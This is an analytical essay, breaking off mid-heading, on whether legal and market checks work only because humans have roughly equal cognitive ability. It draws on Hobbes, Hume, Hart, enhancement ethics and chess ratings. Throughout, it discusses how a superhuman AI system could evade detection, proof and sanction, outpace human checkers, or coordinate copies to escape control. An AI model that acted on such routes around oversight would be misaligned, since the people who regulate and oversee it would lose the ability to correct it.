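# Rough cognitive parity among humans as a precondition for legal and market checks

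## What the claim says

A check is any arrangement by which some people restrain the conduct of another person or organisation. Legal checks rely on rules backed by penalties, as when a regulator fines a bank or an auditor refuses to sign a company's accounts. Market checks work because people can take their business elsewhere. A competitor undercuts a firm that overcharges, and a lender charges a risky borrower more interest. Plenty of misconduct escapes both kinds of check, but where institutions work, most selfish people and firms keep their contracts and publish accounts that are roughly true.

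One explanation for this tolerable record is that humans are about equally clever. A country's best tax lawyer is cleverer than its average tax inspector, but the gap is small enough that some inspector, judge or rival lawyer could work out what the lawyer had done. In this report, the checkers are the people who do the restraining, and the checked party is the person or organisation they restrain. *Rough cognitive parity* means that any advantage in ability the checked party has over the checkers, taken together, is small enough that they can still follow, detect or match what it does.

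If legal and market checks work because humans have roughly equal cognitive abilities, they may not work on a *superhuman system*, an AI system that exceeds the best humans and human organisations at nearly all cognitive work.

### The five steps of a legal check

Suppose the finance director of a furniture company borrows €50 million through a shell company and leaves the loan out of the accounts so that shareholders will think the business is healthier than it is. Five things have to happen for the law to restrain the director.

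1. Somebody writes a rule. Accounting standards oblige a company to report the debts of the companies it controls, because the people who drafted them foresaw this sort of trick.
2. Somebody detects a breach. The auditor notices monthly payments to a firm with no staff and no products, and asks what they are for.
3. Somebody proves it. An investigator traces the payments, finds the agreement that gives the furniture company control of the shell, and explains both to a judge who has never worked in finance.
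4. Somebody imposes a sanction. The court fines the company and bans the director from running another.
5. Somebody enforces the sanction. Officials collect the fine, from the company's bank account if need be.

A clever enough director could break the chain at any point. The loan might take a form that no definition of debt covers, so there is no breach to find. The payments might look like rent. The defence might give the judge a false account of the deal that nobody in the courtroom can refute. The money might be out of reach by the time the fine arrives. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) quotes a similar thought experiment by the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagined an AI with all the world's financial information and laws, and the goal of maximum legal profit. Schneier guessed that some of the resulting tricks would be "simply beyond human comprehension, which means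 we'll never realize they're happening". Against such tricks, a legal check fails at the first two steps, before any case reaches a court.

Since a legal check needs all five steps, its strength is a product. Let p₁ be the chance that a rule covers the conduct, p₂ the chance that somebody then detects the breach, and so on, each chance taken on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. The chance that misconduct ends in an enforced sanction is

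P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅.

P is about 0.59 if every step succeeds nine times in ten, but only about 0.03 if every step succeeds half the time. Suppose a director who cares only about consequences would gain €20 million from the hidden loan and lose €100 million if the law is enforced. The expected loss is €59 million in the first case and about €3 million in the second, so the same penalty deters the director only in the first case. These figures are invented, and real offenders do not calculate so neatly. But they show how a moderate loss of ability at every step can make a check ineffective even though no single step has failed completely.

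Market checks have fewer steps than legal ones. A lender who distrusts the furniture company can refuse to lend without proving anything. But the lender must first suspect something, and only a rival that can make chairs about as well and as cheaply can discipline the company.

A *capability gap* is how far the checked party's ability exceeds the checkers' in the matter at hand. It is easily confused with a gap in information. If a director knows that the company has borrowed €50 million and the auditor doesn't, the auditor only lacks information, and audit law deals with that by letting the auditor demand documents. There would be a capability gap if the auditor had every document and unlimited time and still could not see that the company owed the money.

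### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the argument from parity runs:

1. A check works only if somebody on the checking side can foresee, detect, prove or match the misconduct.
2. Doing any of these takes ability not far below the checked party's.
3. Among humans, the checkers taken together have that ability.
4. A superhuman system would exceed the checkers by so much that they would no longer have it.

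Therefore the record of checks on people and firms does not carry over to a superhuman system.

The argument removes one reason for confidence that courts and markets would cope with a superhuman system, namely that they have coped with greedy and clever parties for centuries. It does not imply that such a system would misbehave, or even that checks on it would fail.

Most of the dispute concerns premise 2. Judging a thing often takes less ability than doing it. For example, a poor chess player can still see that a grandmaster's king is in checkmate. Weak checkers would do well enough against strong parties if misconduct were usually as easy to recognize as checkmate, but not if it were more like a subtle positional mistake that only another strong player notices. Premise 4 is nearly true by definition when the checkers are unaided humans, but it is open to question once they have capable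 AI systems of their own.

The words "taken together" in premise 3 also matter, because they allow wide differences between individuals and exclude only a party that outmatches everyone else combined. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Clarifying two uses of "alignment"*, and the discussion below it, points out that people with different values live mostly in peace despite large differences in power, and that nobody regularly plunders pensioners or small nations. This isn't quite a counterexample to parity, because a robber who could easily overpower a pensioner still has to reckon with the police, the courts and the neighbours. Katja Grace explains in *Might law save us from uncaring AI* that in a group where no agent is more powerful than all the rest combined, law amounts to a promise by a very large coalition to take the victim's side in any smaller conflict. Grace writes about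 power in general, of which cleverness is only one source, and treats the matter as one of degree, since three agents who together hold half of all power would find a takeover easier to organise than millions of people would.

### Who makes the claim

The claim usually appears as a reply to an analogy between corporations and AI. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, describes the analogy in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*. Corporations outperform individual humans at many cognitive tasks and pursue goals that are not humanity's, so by this analogy the world already contains superintelligences with the wrong goals. One might naturally conclude that people could live with a superhuman AI, since they already manage to live with Microsoft.

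*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, states the claim most directly. A corporation operates among other corporations of its own size, alliances of larger ones, governments, trading partners and an opinionated public. All of these consist of people who think as fast as the corporation's own staff and are at least as clever and as good at strategy. A chief executive can also be personally prosecuted or disgraced, even if the crime would have raised the company's earnings, so the people who would have to carry out a corporate crime have their own reasons to refuse. A superhuman system would not be so evenly matched with those around it, because it could think and act faster than people can react, run many perfectly cooperative copies of itself, and use tactics that no human has ever imagined. The entry reasons from definitions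 and gives no cases of a firm that escaped punishment by acting faster than those meant to check it.

*Loss of control*, an introduction to the problem by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives a plainer version of the claim. It says that clever humans do not usually seek vast amounts of power partly because they are "roughly evenly matched against other humans". It also says that AI systems might outmatch humans by far more than any human outmatches another.

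Tony Rost (2026) makes a similar claim about political theory in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. Rost argues that theories of legitimate government rest on an unstated assumption of "cognitive comparability" between rulers and the people they govern. John Rawls, for instance, required that citizens be able to follow the justifications their rulers give, and Philip Pettit required that they be able to contest arbitrary interference. Neither had reason to ask what happens when citizens cannot understand their ruler at all, because no ruler had ever been that far above them in cognitive ability.

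Rost's thesis differs from the four-premise argument in two ways. Rost imagines human institutions trying to hold to account an AI in public office, whereas a regulator or auditor would more often face an AI that trades or runs a business. Much of the reasoning still transfers, because the AI is the party being checked in both settings. The more important difference is that Rost defines comparability as rough parity of cognitive *architecture*, meaning how minds are built, while the four premises concern ability. A pocket calculator's architecture is nothing like a human's, yet it poses no difficulty for auditors, while a human with twice the ability of any other might be very hard to audit despite sharing everyone's architecture.

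### A strong version and a weak one

The claim that checks depend on parity has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that parity is a *necessary condition*, so a check cannot work at all without it. The weak version is that checks get worse as the capability gap widens. In the notation above, the weak version requires only that P falls as the gap grows, perhaps slowly and perhaps never to zero.

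*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the strong version of the claim with a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all of the big decisions. The mice decide by running over a board with options written on it, and the human residents must by law obey. Nobody can say when the arrangement would collapse or what would replace it, but one can predict with fair confidence that the mice would end up with little or no real power. The example is persuasive, but it proves less than it seems to. Mice are less intelligent than humans, but they are also small, unable to speak, and incapable of making an agreement or a threat, and the story does not show which of these differences would cause them to lose power.

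Rost distinguishes *bounded* gaps, where the checkers can still judge the checked party's conduct independently, from *radical* gaps, where they cannot. Central bankers know more about monetary policy than members of parliament do, but the members have economists on their staff and can see whether inflation came in on target, so that gap is bounded. Rost does not treat the boundary as a sharp threshold. A defender of the strong version can accept this and take a middle position, that checks survive any bounded gap and fail under a radical one. This is more plausible than the unqualified claim. But if "radical" means only "wide enough to defeat the checks", the position is true by definition and explains nothing, so the judgement that a gap is radical has to rest on something other than the failure of the checks.

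Neither version makes parity a *sufficient condition* for a working check, and many checks fail among equals. Kolt notes that authorities today detect and punish only some breaches of the law, because human officials have limited time and reasoning power. Checks can also fail for strategic reasons. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, has published an argument that threatening hostile AI systems with legal penalties would not help by default, because each side would already expect the other's most aggressive move. That reasoning would hold however intelligent either side was.

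Different evidence would refute the strong and weak versions of the parity claim. If one mediocre accountant misses another's fraud, that counts against neither version, because parity is claimed to be a precondition for checks, not a guarantee that they work. A check that worked across a radical cognitive gap would refute the strong version, but not the weak one if checks in general still did worse as gaps grew. Refuting the weak version would require evidence that the size of the gap makes no difference.

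### Rival explanations

Parity is not the only thing that humans have in common, and several other shared traits might explain why checks restrain them.

One precondition is physical vulnerability. People can be hurt and locked up, and they cannot be in two places at once. A sanction needs something to act on, and a human always has a body. Kolt lists equivalent sanctions for AI systems, including disabling them, confiscating their assets and destroying them, but warns that these may become impossible in practice once the systems' capabilities exceed those of humans. Hobbes, Hume and Hart all connected law or justice with the fact that no human is too strong for others to harm.

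Another restraint is dependence on other people's cooperation. A minister who wants to rob the treasury needs clerks, and the clerks may refuse or call a newspaper. *Liberty by Design* argues that institutions often stay within the law because employees might refuse an unethical task or expose it, and that a commander cannot easily stage a coup with soldiers who will not fire on civilians. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends the argument to economies and states, which serve human wants fairly well partly because they run on human labour and thinking. On this account, an institution staffed by obedient machines would escape the restraint even if the machines were not especially intelligent.

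Shared values are a third candidate. Most people do not steal even when they could, because they think it wrong or would be ashamed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, observes that societies hold crime down both by making it hard and by teaching children not to commit it. A penalty too weak to deter a ruthlessly self-interested person may be enough for a population of mostly decent people, in which case some of the order credited to the courts is due to upbringing.

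Grace adds that conspiring against the law is difficult. Anyone who wants to overturn it must recruit a majority before word reaches those who would punish the attempt, and recruits have to worry that they may be the next victims after the first successful plunder. The same would apply to a large society of AI systems of similar power. The economist Robin Hanson builds on a related idea in *Prefer Law to Values*, arguing that robots vastly more capable than people would continue to respect human property so long as they used the same law to keep the peace among themselves.

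Not all of these rival explanations threaten the conclusion about AI. A superhuman system might have no body to imprison and no need of human helpers, and it might not share human values. Writers at 80,000 Hours suspect that AI systems could lack the need to cooperate and the instincts for kinship, as well as rough parity with humans. If so, the success of checks among humans would not carry over to AI, even if parity had nothing to do with that success. Of the rival explanations, only the difficulty of conspiracy gives a reason to expect law to survive, and only if there are many AI systems and none is more powerful than the others combined.

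Ordinary experience cannot settle which explanation is right, because almost everyone who has stood before a judge was mortal, relied on other people, had absorbed some of their morals, and was no match for the rest of humanity combined. The informative cases are those in which these conditions do not all occur together, above all those where one person or firm far outclassed the particular people checking it but was as vulnerable and dependent as anyone else.

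## Equality of power as a condition of law

Philosophers connected law with rough equality long before anyone asked whether law could constrain an AI. They disagree about which kind of equality matters and whether law without it would be pointless, unenforceable or not owed.

### Hobbes: law is worth having because nobody can win

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes begins his account of life without government by claiming that people are nearly equal. He argues that even the weakest can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. He finds people even more equal in mind, because prudence is only experience, and people who spend the same time on the same things gain the same amount of it. He adds, perhaps not quite seriously, that nearly everyone is content with their own share of wisdom, which is usually a sign that the shares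 are equal.

For Hobbes, this equality causes conflict. Two people who want the same field each have a fair hope of getting it, and each has reason to strike first. Nobody is strong enough to win for good, so even the strongest person gains from a common power that keeps everyone in check. In chapter 31, Hobbes says that a man of irresistible power would have had no reason to agree to a common government, since he could have ruled everybody as he pleased. Hobbes mentions this man only to explain God's authority, but it follows that without equality, the person who most needed restraining would have no reason to accept law.

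Hobbes's claim that people are equal in mind excludes skill with words and science, by which he means reasoning from general rules and which he thinks very few people have. Tax lawyers and fraudulent traders depend on these skills. His argument from experience also assumes that everybody gathers experience at the same speed. That is roughly true of people, but it would not be true of the AI systems imagined in Arbital's entry on corporations, because those systems think faster than humans and run as many copies.

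### Hume: justice is not owed to the powerless

Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), argues that people have rules of justice because the rules are useful in human circumstances. He tests this by imagining different circumstances. If everything were as plentiful as air, people would have no use for property. He also imagines rational creatures who live among humans but are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never make humans feel the effects of their resentment. Humans ought to treat these creatures gently, he says, but would not be bound by justice in dealing with them, and the creatures could own nothing.

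Hume's argument is about what the strong owe. The creatures might benefit enormously from property rights, but in his view they have no claim to them. He mentions weakness of mind as well as of body, and both matter because they leave the creatures unable to make anyone suffer for wronging them.

Hume also gives two human examples. Europeans were so much more powerful than the native peoples of America that they were tempted to imagine themselves in this position, and they threw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. Men, when united, were strong enough to keep women in slavery, and in many nations did so, but he thought that women could commonly break up the men's alliance by charm and persuasion and so win a share in the rights of society. This was a generous view of eighteenth-century Britain, where a married woman could own very little in her own name. Still, the example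 shows that physically weaker people can gain power over stronger ones by influencing them, and that the strong lose much of their advantage when divided.

### Hart: nobody could enforce the law

Hart turned these ideas into a theory of why legal systems everywhere have some rules in common. In "Laws and Morals", the ninth chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he lists five facts that give people who want to survive a reason to accept rules about violence, property and promises. People are vulnerable to attack, approximately equal, only somewhat altruistic, short of resources, and limited in understanding and strength of will. By "approximate equality" he means that no individual is powerful enough to dominate the others for more than a short time without help, since even the strongest have to sleep. He is referring to overall power, and grants that people differ in strength and even more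 in intellect.

Hart argues that approximate equality gives people a reason to accept a system in which everyone refrains from attacking others. A giant who hardly needed rest, much like the irresistible man in Hobbes, might gain a lot from aggression and little from such a compromise. Approximate equality also makes punishment possible. Some people will always try to enjoy the protection of the rules while breaking them, and society can coerce them only because those who support the law are normally stronger than any likely combination of lawbreakers. If some individuals were vastly more powerful than the rest, the lawbreakers might be the stronger side. Trying to punish them would then fail and be at least as dangerous as the crimes.

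In that case, Hart writes, the weak would submit to the strong on the best terms they could get and live under their protection instead of under law. The strong would sometimes fight one another, but the risk of defeat might keep an uneasy peace, and they might accept rules on matters not worth a war. He thought international relations already looked rather like this. States had differed so much in strength that organised sanctions were impossible for centuries, and international law did not cover anything a state regarded as vital.

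The example supports him only in part. Small states mostly survive, as Matthew Barnett pointed out, but often because they have a strong protector or because great powers balance one another. It is also hard to tell how much inequality between states weakens international law. States have other reasons to refuse a world police force, such as wanting to govern themselves, and they might refuse one even if they were all the same size.

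Of the three philosophers, Hart is the most explicit that this could change. He calls the need for sanctions a *natural necessity*, meaning that it holds as long as human beings and their world keep their main characteristics. So his theory does not guarantee that law would survive the arrival of a party whose abilities fall outside the normal human range.

### From strength to cleverness

These arguments are mostly about vulnerability. Hobbes says that even a strong man can be killed, Hume describes creatures too weak for humans to fear, and Hart imagines a giant who hardly sleeps. They don't show that law needs rough *cognitive* parity. A brilliant swindler is as vulnerable when asleep as anyone else, so a further argument is needed to explain why brilliance should matter.

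That step concerns how people turn another person's vulnerability into a restraint. Let S be the power of the strongest likely group of lawbreakers, and E the combined power of everybody who would uphold the law. The law's supporters cannot bring all of E to bear. They have to notice the wrong, work out who did it, and agree on a response before it is too late. If c is the fraction of their power that they manage to use, sanctions can work only when

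c × E > S.

In a town of 1,000 adults where one is as strong as fifty ordinary people, the other 999 can overpower him if fifty-one of them act together, which takes a little over 5% of their combined strength. But if he is also a gifted liar, and only thirty people ever believe he has done anything wrong, those thirty have only about 3% of that strength, and they lose. He has escaped the law without getting any stronger. Someone of ordinary strength could do the same by concealing a fraud so well that no one acts against him.

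Hobbes argued that the weakest man can kill the strongest by secret plot or by alliance with others, and both methods depend on rough cognitive parity. A plot works only if the victim does not see it coming. An alliance works only if its members can find one another, agree about who threatens them, and resist being bought off one at a time. Hume's view that the strong must fear the resentment of those they wrong also depends on parity, because people do not resent a theft they never discover. The cognitive version of the claim is therefore that a vulnerable party can still escape restraint if it out-thinks everyone who might exploit its vulnerability.

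This repairs the argument but leaves open how wide the gap would have to be. Hart thought people differ more intellectually than physically and still considered them equal enough for law, so the differences among ordinary people evidently do not push c low enough to ruin it. Some uses of force also require little understanding. Frightened people can refuse to deal with a stranger, or smash a machine, without knowing what either was planning.

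Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Enhancement and Civic Virtue* that drugs or other biomedical means of improving people's thinking could make them better citizens. They consider a proposal to enhance only political leaders, and object that voters would still have to watch the leaders for corruption, which would itself take a good deal of thinking. In this example, an enhanced leader is as easy to vote out or imprison as any other, but it is hard to know when to do so.

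Jefferson and colleagues also consider the worry that an enhanced group might become better at lobbying and manipulation, and so turn politics in its own favour. They reply that governments could spread enhancements evenly, that cleverer and better-informed citizens may also be more cooperative, and that a group pursuing its own interests often helps others, for instance by campaigning for better economic management. These are fair reasons to think that enhancement would do more good than harm. But the first reply depends on restoring parity, and the other two suggest that a clever group would need less checking, without showing that less able citizens could check it.

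### Would ordinary people keep their civil liberties?

In a chapter of *Human Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Daniel Wikler asks whether civil liberties presuppose roughly equal mental ability. He imagines a future in which some people have become radically more intelligent than anyone is now. He starts from how societies already treat adults with serious cognitive disabilities. Most adults are free to make bad decisions about their own money and health, but courts sometimes let other people decide for those they find incompetent. Wikler asks whether the enhanced could justly treat everyone else this way.

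The answer depends on what competence is. On a *relativistic* account, people are incompetent if they are far enough below most of those around them in ability. Ordinary people would become incompetent once enough of their neighbours were enhanced, without losing any of their own abilities.

A *threshold* account looks safer. On this account, people are competent if they can manage the tasks of ordinary life, such as signing a lease or consenting to an operation. Extra intelligence above the threshold brings no extra rights, so a professor of finance may not overrule a plumber's choice of mortgage. But the height of the threshold depends on how hard the tasks are, and an enhanced majority would set the tasks. They might write leases with forty interacting conditions because they found them convenient and easy to read. Ordinary people might then be unable, in Wikler's words, to "navigate the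 society that the cognitively-enhanced create for themselves". He concludes that, on either account, ordinary people's right to run their own lives would have no secure foundation. Insisting on that right might even be unfair to the enhanced, who would have to keep everything simple for other people's sake.

Other accounts of competence help ordinary people only somewhat. In *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference*, Roberts (2017) sets the threshold according to how risky a decision is, and gives anyone who meets it a right to be left alone. That threshold would rise too if everyday decisions became riskier in an enhanced society. In *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, den Hartogh (2015) rejects thresholds. He would weigh a person's ability against the harm a decision might do, its importance in terms of the person's own values, and the loss of autonomy if somebody overruled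 it. An ordinary person could then keep control over marriage or religion even if an enhanced neighbour would choose better, but enhanced officials would probably do the weighing.

Gentzel (2023) replies to Wikler that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good, but does not let enhanced people do the same to the cognitively normal. One way to defend this difference is to use an absolute standard of competence. *A Millian Case for Censoring Vaccine Misinformation* recounts that John Stuart Mill intended his principle of liberty for "human beings in the maturity of their faculties", and excluded those who were not yet capable of listening to reason. An ordinary adult can listen to reason however clever the neighbours are. Wikler could answer that maturity only ever mattered because mature people can cope with the society they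 live in. But it is hard to see why ordinary adults who have not changed should lose their freedom because a neighbour is cleverer.

Gentzel's argument concerns what the enhanced may rightly do and leaves open what would stop them from doing otherwise. That depends partly on how many of them there are. Wikler's enhanced people are a majority, so they could also outvote everyone else. Bognar (2025), in *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, considers the more familiar fear of an enhanced elite and a vast underclass, and supposes that this division arises in a decent liberal democracy. That underclass would at least be large enough to form the kind of alliance Hobbes described, if its members could agree on what the elite was doing to them.

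### Children, disabled people and third parties

An obvious objection to the whole tradition is that law protects people who are too weak to threaten anyone. A baby cannot plot, form alliances or make an adult fear its resentment, yet killing a baby is murder. The same is true of severely disabled adults.

Martha Nussbaum and Allen Buchanan have made this a central criticism of theories that base justice on mutual advantage. Nussbaum argues in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that social contract theories imagine a bargain between people of roughly equal power, and therefore treat people with serious impairments as an afterthought. Buchanan, in a 1990 article, contrasts *justice as reciprocity*, which covers only those who can contribute to or disrupt cooperation, with *subject-centred* justice, which rests on a person's own needs and capacities. Both give good reasons to reject Hume's view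 that the strong owe the powerless only kindness. But their criticism does not refute Hart's point about enforcement, because a baby's right to protection protects it only if somebody acts on that right.

Suppose an uncle manages a six-year-old's inheritance and steals some of it. The child cannot read the accounts or hire a lawyer, but a court can appoint an accountant as capable as the uncle to go through the books. Parity has to hold between the stronger party and the enforcer, but the two parties to the dispute can be unequal to any degree.

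The protectors may need checking too, because a guardian can rob a ward as easily as a relative can. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* (the title uses a term now out of favour) argues that parents, professionals and legal advocates should share the decisions for people who cannot make their own. One advantage is that each can notice when another abuses the position.

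Third parties must also be willing to help, and parity does not make them willing. Hart admits that a society can keep order among its dominant members while denying basic protection to everyone else, as slave-owning societies did. Sherwin (1986), in *Opening Hart's Concept of Law*, objects that Hart's minimum set of rules therefore cannot guarantee legitimate authority or rule out law that is merely coercive. The example of slavery also weakens Robin Hanson's argument that robots would respect human property because they would need the same law to keep peace among themselves. Slave-owners relied on property law among themselves, and that law treated slaves as property.

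Ronald Bailey, writing in The New Atlantis (2011), expects that existing institutions would let enhanced and unenhanced people live together in peace. That is plausible if some enhanced people join the police and the courts, because they could follow what other enhanced people were doing. No individual human could do the same with a superhuman AI system. A human judge would be nearly as outmatched as a child, and any enforcer equal to the system would have to be a large organisation of people or another AI.

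## How far apart human minds are

A tax lawyer might outmatch an inspector by analyzing a problem more deeply, thinking faster, knowing more law, or working with twenty colleagues. Anyone who claims that checks depend on rough parity has to specify which of these kinds of advantage matters and how large it can get before the checks begin to fail.

### Four kinds of advantage

*Depth of reasoning* is the ability to solve problems that a weaker mind can't solve, such as working out how three harmless-looking contracts combine to move a profit abroad. *Speed* is how quickly a mind does the same thinking, and *breadth of knowledge* is how much it knows without looking things up or asking. *Coordinated copies* are minds that work towards one aim without quarrelling or leaking information, and one party can have more of them than another.

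Checkers can make up for some disadvantages more easily than others. An inspector who knows no shipping law can call someone who does, and an understaffed tax office can hire more people. Speed is harder to increase because, as Arbital points out in its comparison of corporations and superintelligences, people do not think faster by working together. Firms do much better at work that divides into parts, so Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But some problems need a single mind to hold all the pieces at once, and colleagues can share their thoughts only by talking and writing. An AI system might tackle such a problem by enlarging one mind, which no employer can do.

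Humans cannot copy themselves either. A fraudster who wants twenty helpers has to recruit twenty people, and any of them might talk.

A party can also be ahead in one respect and behind in another. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that no single scale ranks all minds, because any such scale rests on an arbitrary choice of which tasks count and how much. They expect AI systems to be superhuman at some things and poor at others, sometimes within the same field. An auditor might catch such a system through a mistake that no human accountant would make. But the auditor should stay alert afterwards, because on this view one such mistake is little evidence of weakness elsewhere.

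### Ability, information and resources

The auditor who did not know about the furniture company's loan faced an *information gap*, which access to the documents would close. If a bank sends forty lawyers to a hearing and the government can afford only two, there is a *resource gap*, which a bigger budget would close. A *capability gap* is one that would remain after both remedies. Suppose a power company places bids in an electricity market in a pattern that raises prices across the country. The regulator has every bid on file, a hundred analysts and plenty of time, but none of the analysts can tell the pattern from ordinary trading.

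Each kind of gap can produce another. A clever party can work out which records an inspector will ask for and keep the revealing facts out of them. A rich party can hire ability, but only ability that some person already has. Even the richest company cannot hire a lawyer better than the best one alive, and a government willing to pay can usually hire somebody nearly as good.

### Small differences in ability, large differences in output

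The psychologist David Wechsler, in *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935), collected about ninety sets of measurements to find out how much people differ. He compared the second-highest person in each thousand with the second-lowest. Among 96,239 American soldiers, the taller was 1.28 times the height of the shorter. The ratio was 1.04 for body temperature, 2.02 for the high jump, 2.30 for IQ, 2.50 for sorting cards and 3.81 for a hard learning test. Wechsler concluded that people differ less than is usually believed.

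William Stephenson, who reviewed the book, admired it but objected that the ratios depend on the choice of units. University College London gave applicants an intelligence test on which the equivalent scores were about 50 and 400, a ratio of eight. A test with more questions would have increased the ratio, because the quickest candidates would have kept scoring while the slowest got almost nothing right. The objection is sound, especially for the IQ figure. The IQ scale, unlike height, has an arbitrary zero, so a person with an IQ of 140 does not have twice as much of anything as a person with an IQ of 70.

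Studies of what people produce find much larger differences. In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) tested whether the output of 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, in 198 groups, looked more like a bell curve or a *power law*, a distribution in which a few people can account for much of the total. The power law fitted better in 186 groups. Among researchers, the top 1% produced 10% of the papers and the top 5% produced 26%. Of 25,006 authors in agriculture, 460 had ten or more papers in the leading journals, whereas a bell curve would have given about 35.

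The test could show only which of two curves fitted better, not whether either fitted well. In *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (2017), Joo, Aguinis and Bradley compared seven kinds of distribution across 229 groups. In 75% of the groups, a distribution with fewer extreme performers than a pure power law fitted best. They think the most likely cause is that some people consistently produce more per year than others, and the differences add up.

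Wechsler's narrow range and these lopsided totals can both be right, because small differences in ability can produce large differences in output. Wechsler himself thought that a genius is only slightly more able than a merely superior person, but achieves vastly more as a result. This can happen when the chances of success at several steps multiply. Suppose a paper needs eight things to go right, from finding a good question to answering the referees. A researcher who is 30% more likely than another to succeed at each will finish 1.3⁸, or about 8.2, times as many papers. Competition can have a similar effect. If every client wants the best barrister in town, one who is slightly better than the others may get most of the important cases.

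For most checks, ability matters more than output. Reviewers who have published five papers can still check the work of a scientist who has published fifty, because they only have to follow the paper, not write it. But small disadvantages also multiply across the five steps of a legal check.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that the human range is wide. In one year's Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and at least one scored 100. Chess programs took roughly forty years to go from mediocre human play to world-champion level. The page does not estimate how far ability could go beyond the best humans.

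A wide range of human ability would be mildly reassuring about checks, because it would mean that courts already cope with large gaps. If people are nearly alike, courts have never had to face one. But the range across the whole population matters less than the gap between the best offenders and the best people available to catch them, because a country does not choose its fraud investigators at random.

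### A worked example from chess

In chess it is possible to measure that distance, because the ratings come from players' results against one another. In the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, a lead of 400 gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. A player with an 800-point lead would drop about one point in a hundred games, perhaps by drawing two of them.

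Magnus Carlsen leads the December 2026 rating list with 2804 points, and Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura are each 12 points behind, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Dommaraju Gukesh, not Carlsen, was world champion when he began defending the title against Javokhir Sindarov on 24 November, according to IANS's *World Chess Championship* (2026). A beginner might be rated 800 and an ordinary club player about 1600. The strongest chess programs are rated roughly 3600, but that figure comes from games between programs and is not strictly comparable with human ratings.

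| Player | Rating | Expected score against Carlsen |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | about 800 | 0.00001 |
| Club player | about 1600 | 0.001 |
| Caruana or Nakamura | 2792 | 0.48 |
| Strongest engines | about 3600 | 0.99 |

Humans span a wide range on this scale. Carlsen is about 1,200 points above the club player, while the engine is only about 800 points above Carlsen. But the best humans are close together. Carlsen would be expected to score only about 52 points in a hundred games against either of his nearest rivals. If he cheated in a way that only a very strong player could notice, several people would be strong enough to notice. So there is rough cognitive parity among humans at chess, but not between humans and the engine, because no human is within several hundred points of it.

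### Knowing who will win but not how

Chess also illustrates what it would be like to face a radical gap. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* discusses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves, so a weaker player cannot predict them all. The weaker player can still predict who will win. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that as a program gets stronger, observers become more certain that it will win and less certain of its next move.

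Suppose a spectator gives odds on each move the chess computer Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those same odds. The spectator's forecast of the next move is then the same for both programs. But a move that surprises the spectator is probably a strong one if Deep Blue made it and a blunder if RandomBlue did.

A regulator watching a much cleverer company would interpret an odd transaction as a slip or as part of a plan depending on how able it thought the company was. It might correctly expect the company to come out ahead, but it could not foresee the particular acts involved, and courts punish particular acts, not predicted success. The regulator could still infer a goal from past results. If a company's reorganisations always end with no tax to pay, the regulator can guess the purpose of the next one.

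Unpredictable behaviour does not prove superior ability. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a program may surprise people because it searches among options they find hard to think about, even if it is less competent overall.

### Closed games and open domains

In noughts and crosses, greater intelligence stops helping once both players know the basic strategy, because both can then play perfectly and every game is a draw. In an *open domain*, where nobody can list all the possible moves in advance, the stronger party may win by doing something the weaker party never considered.

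*rich domain*, a note on the Alignment Forum, describes a closely related idea. A domain is rich if its strategies are too numerous and too irregularly arranged for people to find all the best ones, and if people don't know enough about it to firmly rule out a given outcome. The note ranks four games from least to most rich: noughts and crosses as a purely logical game, chess, Go, and noughts and crosses played in the real world, where players can do more than mark squares. A companion note, *real is rich*, lists some options open to a real chess player, such as annoying the opponent, bribing the referees, or tampering with the cameras to make the opponent appear to have cheated.

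Some options would baffle the weaker side even if it saw them in advance. Arbital gives the example of someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. This person could understand running cold river water past the walls, but would not recognize a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they would not know the facts that explain how it works. They would feel the cold once somebody switched it on, though. Similarly, checkers who cannot foresee a scheme may still notice its effects if they are obvious and arrive in time. A scheme that leaves a pension fund empty in thirty years might have no visible effect until it is too late to recover the money.

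The size of the problem depends on the field. *strong uncontainability* points out that a powerful agent could be beyond human anticipation in some domains and not in others. Working out every way to avoid a tax, for example, is much more open-ended than checking whether a column of figures adds up.

Comparing law to chess can make a gap in skill look either less or more decisive than it is. A lawyer can do things that no chess player can, such as finding a new reading of a statute or persuading parliament to change it. But the state, unlike a chess player, starts with more resources than its opponent, can change the rules after a defeat, and can sometimes reopen a case years later. A judge can also decide whether a company broke the law without being good at the company's business. If lawyers had Elo ratings, a lead of 800 points would not mean winning 99 cases in a hundred, because some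 facts are so damning that the better lawyer still loses.

### Deutsch: differences of speed and memory

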